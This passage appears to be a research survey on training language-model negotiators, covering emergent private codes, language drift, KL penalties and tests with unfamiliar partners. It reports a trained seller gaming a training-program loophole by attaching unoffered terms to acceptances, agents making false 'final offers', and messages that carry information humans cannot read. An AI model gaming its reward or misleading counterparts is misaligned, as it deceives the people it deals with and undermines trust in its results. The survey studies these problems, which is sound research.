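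### When selfish agents have something to say

A private code is useful only if the sender gains by informing the receiver. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues studied this in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), using small networks that hadn't been trained on human language. Two agents trained together to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Depending on the experiment, they could exchange formal proposals, strings of meaningless symbols, both or neither. The symbols were **cheap talk**, meaning that they didn't commit the sender to anything and the receiver couldn't check them. When the agents had only symbols, each had to decide whether to accept a proposal it couldn't see.

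Agents rewarded for their own points didn't benefit from the symbols. Together they earned 75% of the highest possible total with symbols and 77% with no communication. They mostly repeated a single symbol and took turns claiming everything. When they could exchange formal proposals as well, they reached 87%.

Agents rewarded for the sum of both scores developed a code. They reached 99% of the maximum when they could exchange symbols and 95% when they could not communicate. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess each agent's private item values from the messages, with chance accuracy at 20%. For these agents, it guessed the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time but the first agent's only 26% of the time. One agent had become the speaker and the other the listener. For the selfish agents, which were rewarded only for their own scores, accuracy was at most 25%.

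The codes also differed between pairs of agents. In one experiment, an agent trained with several partners and used different symbols with each. Cao and colleagues ranked two-symbol sequences by frequency, and the rankings for different partners had correlations of only −0.23 to 0.27. An agent that learned one of these codes would probably understand little of another.

These results fit game theory's long-standing prediction that cheap talk carries no information once the parties' interests differ enough. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a similar failure among selfish agents in social dilemmas. Cao and colleagues suspect that the one-off game contributed, since an agent that will meet the same partner again has more reason to be truthful.

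Language models, by contrast, already share a language. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), models without negotiation training asked for shares of a limited supply. In the competitive version of the game, conversation in English raised joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%. The requests fitted within the supply in 69.5% of rounds, up from 21.8%. Even competitors gain from avoiding a clash that leaves both worse off.

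### Keeping two learners close to English

Freezing one agent protects its English but also prevents it from adapting to its partner. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, measured this drawback in a translation game. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and another translates the English into German. The training rewards them only for the German, so any drift appears in the English. The researchers scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

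When the two agents learned together, the German score rose by 11.3 points from 15.7, while the English score fell by 10.2 from 29.4. The English came to include invented words such as "cfighting". When the first agent was frozen, the English stayed the same, but the German score rose by only 5.3 points.

Seeded iterated learning avoids most of this trade-off by repeating a short cycle:

1. The researchers copy the current agent, called the student, to create a teacher.
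2. The teacher trains with its partner for a limited time, which improves its results but may introduce odd wording.
3. The teacher translates a new batch of sentences, and the student learns to imitate them.
4. The improved student becomes the starting point for the next cycle.

The student imitates for only a limited number of steps, so it picks up regular patterns more readily than irregular ones. This raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English score. When the researchers stopped the cycle and returned to ordinary joint training, the English soon deteriorated.

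Lu and colleagues also tried adding imitation of human translations to joint training, much as Lewis and colleagues had. With a low weight on imitation, the German improved by 11.8 points but the English drifted. A high weight stopped the drift but left the German 3.6 points below seeded iterated learning. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), the group found that mixed training could collapse late in a run, while seeded iterated learning fitted human text less well. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

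The translation agents had no reason to mislead each other, since both got a higher reward when the English was accurate. In haggling, the teacher might learn to get a better price with a false "final offer". The student could easily learn this too, because the phrase is ordinary English. Seeded iterated learning should therefore help prevent private codes, but it offers no obvious protection against misleading statements.

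### What a KL penalty discourages

Recent negotiation studies more often use a KL penalty, which is much better at preventing a model from developing a private code than from repeating a formula. Suppose the reference model uses two opening sentences equally often. If the trained model always uses the first, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it always uses a new sentence that the reference model would produce once in a million times, the divergence is about 13.8. A common phrase such as "this is my final offer" adds little to the penalty, even when it is false.

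Sullivan and Koller measure drift in the opposite direction, by how well the trained model covers what people would write. By their measure, a model that almost never produces some sentence that people often write has drifted very far, even if everything it writes is plain English. Researchers comparing drift figures need to know which direction each study uses.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, but the proof depends on how drift is measured. The best possible model gives all its probability to the most likely answer, which makes its drift infinite however readable its reasoning is. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a negotiator has to become unreadable to get better deals. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, though they argue that this still counts as a change in language.

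However, Sullivan and Koller cite practical evidence of a trade-off between readability and performance in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese as it reasoned. A penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance.

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer without a KL penalty and it still haggled in readable English, so the penalty isn't always needed to keep a negotiator's language understandable. The seller was frozen and couldn't learn a private code, so a buyer that used one would have lost deals. The seller never saw the buyer's private reasoning, so in a model like this, strange language may appear in the reasoning well before it appears in the messages.

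### Private codes in large models

Trained language models now seem more prone to stock phrases, formatting faults and misleading claims than to private codes. Hua and colleagues' buyer learned to announce "final offers", while Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers developed stock openings and included stray formatting in their messages. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, training made messages less honest, but the published messages are easy to read. The jointly trained seller's advantage didn't depend on the messages.

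Liao and colleagues found the nearest thing to a private code in GPT-3.5, which habitually wrote down the other player's items instead of its own. Only the model's copy could interpret the list correctly, but a check for strange vocabulary would have missed the habit because each word kept its usual meaning.

Large models can produce less readable codes when asked. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers prompted models to invent a vocabulary for describing images to each other. Some of the resulting vocabularies were hard for outsiders to interpret and may have been more efficient than ordinary language. *GlossoGen* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models developed structured languages over repeated rounds of a game about identifying objects. The goal in these experiments was communication, whereas a haggling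 agent often gains by withholding information.

Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest another reason codes are rare in haggling. Drift was greater when reinforcement learning had to teach a model something it couldn't already do, and models have already seen bargaining in human text. When drift did occur, separate runs that started from the same model and data developed different language. If this also happens to negotiators, two agents could each work well with their own training partner but misunderstand each other.

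The risk is probably highest when both sides learn for a long time, share a reward and have no penalty for unusual wording. To test for it, researchers could train a classifier like Cao and colleagues' to guess the negotiators' private values from their messages, and ask people to guess the same values from the same messages. If the classifier did much better than the people, the messages would contain information that ordinary English doesn't convey.

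## Tests with partners not met in training

A negotiator can do well with its training partner and badly with a stranger for several reasons. It may ask for too much, as the 2017 agents did with people. It may follow a sensible convention that the stranger doesn't share. Or it may have learned to exploit a weakness that only its training partner has. Any of these can lower the deal rate or the score, so a drop like the one Liu and colleagues' buyer had with GPT-5.4 isn't enough to establish which of them caused it.

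### Four sellers and two new buyers

Tabacof and Joglekar designed their study to test sellers against unfamiliar buyers. They trained the sellers from four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. During training, GPT-5.4-mini played the buyer in 80% of negotiations and GPT-5.5 in the rest. The sellers then faced GPT-5.6-Terra, a later model from the same family as the training buyers, and Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a different company. Every seller played the same 1,152 negotiations, half with each buyer.

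The seller always speaks first. Each turn has a short message and a formal action, which either proposes terms or accepts. A running list holds every term either side has named, and accepting closes the deal on the terms in that list. The score is the contract's value to the seller, from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if the talks fail.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model size at two learning rates, one three times the other. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. They measured the results after 104 updates at the lower rate and 56 at the higher rate.

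| Seller | Score before training | Gain at the lower rate | Gain at the tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12B | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31B | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the lower rate, the smallest seller's average contract improved from 0.469 to 0.496, but its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9%, so its score hardly changed. At the tripled rate, it improved on both measures.

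In the lower-rate column, larger models seem to learn more from negotiation training, but the two larger models also have a different architecture from the two smaller ones and used far more computing power. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once at each rate, and their error bars reflect the choice of scenarios, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ. The pattern is also weaker at the tripled rate, where the 4.5B seller gained the most.

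At the tripled rate, the 12B seller scored 0.601, higher than Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) in the same role. The untrained 12B model scored about as well as those two, so most of its lead came from training.

### Stating terms at the start

The sellers' instructions tell them to begin conversationally, and the untrained sellers mostly did. The untrained 31B seller named at least one contract term in its first message in 26.0% of negotiations. After training at the tripled rate, it did so in 99.7% and named about six terms on average. It would have scored 0.757 if the buyer had accepted those opening terms, but its actual deals scored about 0.62, so it was opening high and then conceding.

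The next table shows how much of the two larger sellers' improvement came at the buyer's expense. It covers only scenarios in which the seller reached a deal both before and after training.

| Seller and learning rate | First messages that name terms, before and after | Change for the seller | Change for the buyer | Buyer's loss as a share of the seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, lower | 2.4%, 35.8% | +0.065 | −0.057 | 88% |
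| 12B, tripled | 2.4%, 76.6% | +0.077 | −0.042 | 55% |
| 31B, lower | 26.0%, 75.4% | +0.078 | −0.072 | 93% |
| 31B, tripled | 26.0%, 99.7% | +0.080 | −0.039 | 48% |

At the lower rate, the sellers mostly took value from the buyers. At the tripled rate, the sellers gained slightly more and the buyers lost less, because the contracts were worth more to the two sides combined. In all four rows, at least three quarters of the seller's gain came from terms such as price, where the parties want opposite things. Both sides can still benefit from trading one such term for another, since a seller may care more about price and a buyer more about the delivery date.

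Opening with terms can't fully explain the gains. At the tripled rate, the 4.5B seller improved more than any other but named terms in only 20.7% of its first messages. Tabacof and Joglekar also chose these measures after seeing the results. They suggest holding sellers to a fixed opening to test how much the opening matters.

The three larger sellers closed at least 99.7% of their negotiations both before and after training, so bargaining harder lost them almost no deals. But these buyers had little reason to leave, because they were instructed that any deal above their reservation value was better than none, and they had no other supplier. The no-deal penalty gave the sellers no reason to leave either. The results are good evidence that learned demands can work on unfamiliar language models instructed to prefer a deal to none, but weak evidence about buyers who are prepared to walk away.

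The sellers' improvement carried over less clearly to a new subject. Tabacof and Joglekar kept used-car sales out of training and tested each seller on 128 such sales. Only two of the eight gains were clearly above zero, and the 31B seller trained at the tripled rate improved by 0.006. A sample this small can easily miss an effect of 0.03, so the skill may have transferred without this test detecting it.

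### A gain that depended on the buyer

Tabacof and Joglekar trained another 2.3B seller at ten times the lower rate. It scored 0.473 overall, the highest of any seller that size and 0.050 more than before training. The whole gain came from negotiations with GPT-5.6-Terra, a buyer from the same family as the training buyers, where the seller's score rose by 0.112. With Claude Sonnet 5, the seller's score fell by 0.012, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

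The transcripts look much worse than the score. The seller leaked a fragment of its formal action, usually a stray bracket, into the message in 91.6% of its turns. It began 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate", up from 16.1%, and sometimes sent the buyer a blank template that asked for the seller's specialty. When talks failed, it typically repeated the same refusal to concede for all twelve turns. Its deal rate fell to 87.6%, and in the deals it closed, the buyers lost as much as the seller gained.

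The seller had also learned to use a loophole. In training, a seller could attach new terms to its acceptance and the program would apply them, so the seller could close on terms the buyer had never offered. The test program ignored such additions. This seller attached them to 56% of its closing acceptances, compared with at most 5% for the untrained and lower-rate sellers. Some of its training reward may therefore have come from a fault in the program rather than from bargaining.

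The study used only one test buyer from each family, so it can't show that the family caused the difference. Claude Sonnet 5 might simply resist pressure more than GPT-5.6-Terra. Testing several buyers from each company would help separate the two explanations.

The KL penalty measures a model's distance from its starting point, and that distance did not reveal the problem. It was smaller for this seller (0.313), which had become dependent on its old partners, than for the 31B seller trained at the tripled rate (0.437), which had none of these formatting faults and scored almost the same with both buyers.

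Tests with new partners can also give wrong results. An early version of Tabacof and Joglekar's test program deleted the seller's message before the buyer saw it and halved the number of turns, among other errors. Correcting the errors changed some scores by about 0.4, more than four times the largest gain from training. Tabacof and Joglekar discarded the earlier results.

### Different ideas of a fair deal

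Two negotiators can also fail when neither is greedy. Stastny and colleagues consider companies that train agents separately and deploy them without agreeing on how to share the gains from a deal. They study this with small neural networks instead of language models. In their simplest game, each player chooses B or S.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
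| Player 1 chooses S | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

Choosing B together gives the highest total payoff. Choosing S together is best for the worse-off player. If both follow the same coin toss, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, which gives the largest product. Each option follows from a reasonable principle, but players who follow different principles can end up with nothing.

The researchers trained agents to play this game repeatedly with LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. They didn't give these agents a principle of fairness. Separate runs settled on different outcomes, all of them efficient, and agents from different runs often failed when paired. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs cooperated. The failures therefore came from the game having more than one good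 way to cooperate, not just from pairing agents that hadn't trained together.

In a harder game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. They can collect some coins only by acting together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Each can collect certain other coins alone. Taking only the shared coins produces the highest total, but a fairer arrangement sometimes lets the less favoured player take a coin alone.

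The agents in this test cooperated according to a chosen principle and punished a partner that departed from it. Some agents maximised the total, some also tried to limit inequality, and some could follow either principle. A score of 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the principles.

| | Player 2 maximises the total | Player 2 limits inequality | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
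| Player 1 maximises the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Player 1 limits inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Player 1 accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two mismatched pairs score very differently, 0.12 and 0.92. A likely explanation is that each player in the failing pair follows the principle that favours itself, while each player in the successful pair follows the one that favours its partner. The mixed pairs in Nash's demand game differ in the same way.

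Punishment can make a disagreement worse. Stastny and colleagues found that their agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and retaliated. The flexible agents first check whether the partner's behaviour fits another principle on their list. If it does, they choose again from the list at random, and they punish only behaviour that fits none of the principles. Making only player 1 flexible raised the failing pair's score from 0.12 to 0.91.

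A flexible agent concedes to a stubborn partner. If a company knows that other negotiators will adapt, it can do better by deploying one that insists on its preferred principle. If every company does this, the agents fail to agree. Stastny and colleagues argue that no method fully avoids this trade-off between reaching agreement and being hard to exploit.

Their agents also had help that most negotiators lack. They knew each other's rewards exactly, whereas a buyer and seller usually hide their reservation prices. The researchers supplied the list of principles in advance. A language model could at least discuss with its partner what would be fair. Stastny and colleagues propose training agents to do this but didn't test the idea.

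### Self-play agents among strangers in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a much larger game in which to test conventions. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, and the support order has to match the attack exactly. If two allies agree on a target but both plan to support, nobody attacks. It may not matter which of them attacks, as long as both expect the same one to.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* tested agents in the version of Diplomacy without messages, placing one agent in games with six copies of another. Scores depend on territory and add up to 100%, so seven equally successful players would average 14.3% each. DORA learned entirely from self-play. SearchBot uses models trained on human games, and the third agent in the table began self-play from such models.

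| Single agent | Its six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Self-play from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Self-play from human data | 0.5% |
| Self-play from human data | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Self-play from human data | 2.2% |

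The two DORA runs used the same method and differed only in their random seed, yet each did badly among copies of the other. If one were the better player, it should have done well as the outsider. The results suggest that the runs had learned different ways of coordinating. This is a harsh test, however, because the outsider faces six opponents that already work well together, which would not happen in a price negotiation between two strangers.

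Starting from human data made a large difference to the third agent, which did very well among SearchBots but remained incompatible with DORA. Language models also start from human data, but self-play can gradually erode that advantage. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that the agent that started from human data predicted only 37.8% of the orders people gave, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

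### Keeping self-play close to human play

Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL to make an agent strong without letting it stray far from human habits. Each player tries to maximise

expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ τ).

Here π is the player's probability distribution over moves, τ is the distribution of a model trained to imitate people, and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. The algorithm applies the penalty to every player, so the simulated partners also stay close to human play.

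If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best choice is to make each move with a probability proportional to τ × exp(reward/λ), where τ is the move's probability under the imitation model. For example, suppose people in the seller's position demand 5 points out of 10 in 90% of negotiations and 7 points in the rest, and that a demand of 5 earns 4 points on average while a demand of 7 earns 5. The agent would demand 7 about 12% of the time with λ at 5, barely more often than people do, 23% with λ at 1, and 94% with λ at 0.2. It would never make a demand to which the imitation model assigns zero probability, however profitable.

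Jacob and colleagues used piKL to choose moves during play in Diplomacy without messages. With a fairly strong penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate human play, the agent predicted human moves as well as that model did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of it. A much weaker penalty produced an agent that was both stronger and better at predicting human moves than similar agents with no penalty.

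They also filled games at random from a pool of eight agents. The piKL agent averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar agent without the penalty and 7.9% for the imitation model. Most of its advantage over imitation therefore came from looking ahead. Its 1.6-point lead over the agent without the penalty could be chance, since each average has a standard error of 0.7.

For their Diplodocus agents, Bakhtin and colleagues built piKL into self-play training. They drew λ at random for each simulated player, so some partners stayed close to human habits and others focused more on winning. The agent played with a low λ, so it could respond well to human-like partners without copying their mistakes. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, the two Diplodocus agents ranked first and third on a measure of playing strength.

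Cicero was the first of these agents to negotiate in words. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combines a planner with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The language model learned from about 40,000 online games with nearly 13 million messages between people. The planner chooses moves for Cicero and the player it is talking to, and the language model writes a message that fits those moves. Several filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much.

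Conversation also changes the planner's predictions, because the imitation model behind τ takes the messages as input. If England agrees to withdraw a fleet, the planner assigns a higher probability to a withdrawal, but it also accounts for whether England would gain by breaking the promise. Cicero's own messages reflect the move it plans to make at the time, which kept them largely honest. Self-play training included no conversations and adjusted only the strategic part of the system, so it couldn't distort the language of Cicero's messages.

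Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, who weren't told during the games that one player was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This is strong evidence that an agent trained partly by self-play can negotiate in language with people it has never met. The games didn't include a version of Cicero that wasn't kept close to human play, so they don't show how much that constraint contributed to its success. The method also needs a large record of human behaviour, which was available from online Diplomacy games, but the public collections of human haggling are much smaller.

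### Other-Play

Some methods prepare an agent for partners it has not met without using human data. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates one with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

In ordinary self-play, a pair of agents settles on one of the nine identical 1-point levers. Another pair probably settles on a different one, so agents from separate runs match only about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play randomly relabels these levers for each agent during training. An agent then can't rely on its partner to pick the same one, so it learns to choose the 0.9-point lever, the only one with a different payoff. Agents from separate runs all make this choice and earn 0.9 points.

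In the cake game, one could similarly swap the roles of buyer and seller at random during training. Players who had settled on 6 slices for the seller and 4 for the buyer would then face a partner following the opposite convention half the time. They would average 3.5 slices each, compared with 5 for an even split, so training would favour the even split.

The method depends on several conditions that negotiations often lack:

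- **The designer has to know the game's symmetries.** Swapping roles works for the cake because both players want the same thing. In the earlier game of books, hats and balls, no relabelling turns Ann's position into Bob's.
- **The players share a reward.** The theory covers fully cooperative games, whereas a buyer and seller each want a larger share of the surplus.
- **The partner has trained in a compatible way.** An ordinary self-play agent never chooses the 0.9 lever, so an Other-Play agent would earn nothing with it.

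In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about hidden cards, Other-Play agents scored higher than ordinary self-play agents when paired with partners from separate training runs. Preliminary tests also showed higher scores with people.

Even when the first two conditions hold, Other-Play can leave several equally good solutions that don't work together. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) prove that Other-Play is therefore not always optimal, and they add a tie-breaking rule. The rule solves the formal problem, but both sides have to use the same one, and Treutlein and colleagues point out that the original purpose was to avoid arbitrary agreements of this kind.

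### Training with many partners

A more direct approach is to train an agent with a varied pool of partners. If the pool is varied enough, a habit that works with only one of them earns little reward. The approach assumes that later partners will resemble some of those in the pool. The number of partners matters less than their differences, because ten buyers built from one model may share the same weakness. Tabacof and Joglekar's training pool held two models, both from the GPT family, and the seller trained at the highest rate still depended on a GPT buyer.

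An agent also has to recognise what kind of partner it is facing. Suppose half the partners accept demands of up to 8 points out of 10 and the rest only up to 4. If the agent can't tell them apart, it averages 4 points whether it demands 8 or 4. If it can, it averages 6. It may not have time to find out in a short negotiation, and Chawla and colleagues suspected that this was why their training with several partners was unstable.

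Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that methods without human data, including Other-Play and partner pools, had worked in simplified settings but had not matched people in large collaborative games. But Kwon and colleagues' tests with people suggested that an agent that stays close to recorded human play may bargain too softly.

### What nobody has tested with language models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained language models to haggle in separate runs and then paired a buyer from one run with a seller from another. Research on incompatible conventions has mainly used small networks and game-playing agents that don't use language. It shows that self-play can produce such conventions, but not how common they are among language models that already share English and the habit of splitting the difference.

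Some recent studies pair different language models. *PieArena* has each model negotiate with every other in both roles and varies which side speaks first. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* pairs Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every combination, over 720 games in total. The researchers didn't train these models to negotiate, so the pairings can't reveal conventions that such training creates.

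Piche and colleagues came closer to testing agents with unfamiliar partners when they paired language-model agents that had trained under different rewards. In their Trust-and-Split game, though, excessive demands never cause a deal to fail, so the test could not measure how often agents lose deals by demanding too much, which is the most important problem in haggling.

A suitable experiment would train a buyer and seller together several times, starting from the same model and changing only the random seed. Five runs would give 25 combinations of buyer and seller, 20 of them between strangers. Researchers could then look for different patterns in the results:

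| Cause of poor results | Expected pattern | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive demands | One seller loses deals with most buyers from other runs, while other sellers do well with the same buyers | That seller asks for less |
| Mismatched conventions | Most sellers do well with their own buyer, but each fails with some strangers and succeeds with others | Either party adopts the other's convention |
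| Overfitting to one partner | A seller gets unusually good terms from its own buyer and ordinary or poor terms from others, even when deals close | Training with more varied partners |

The causes can overlap. The 2.3B seller that Tabacof and Joglekar trained at the highest rate refused to concede and also improved with only one of its two buyers. A single failed pair is even harder to interpret. When a seller that demands 7 fails to reach a deal with a buyer that demands 5, the seller may be greedy or may have learned a division that its own buyer always accepted. Testing the same seller with buyers that demand 3, 4 and 5 would show how much it loses with each, and letting the talks continue after a refusal would show whether it can adapt.
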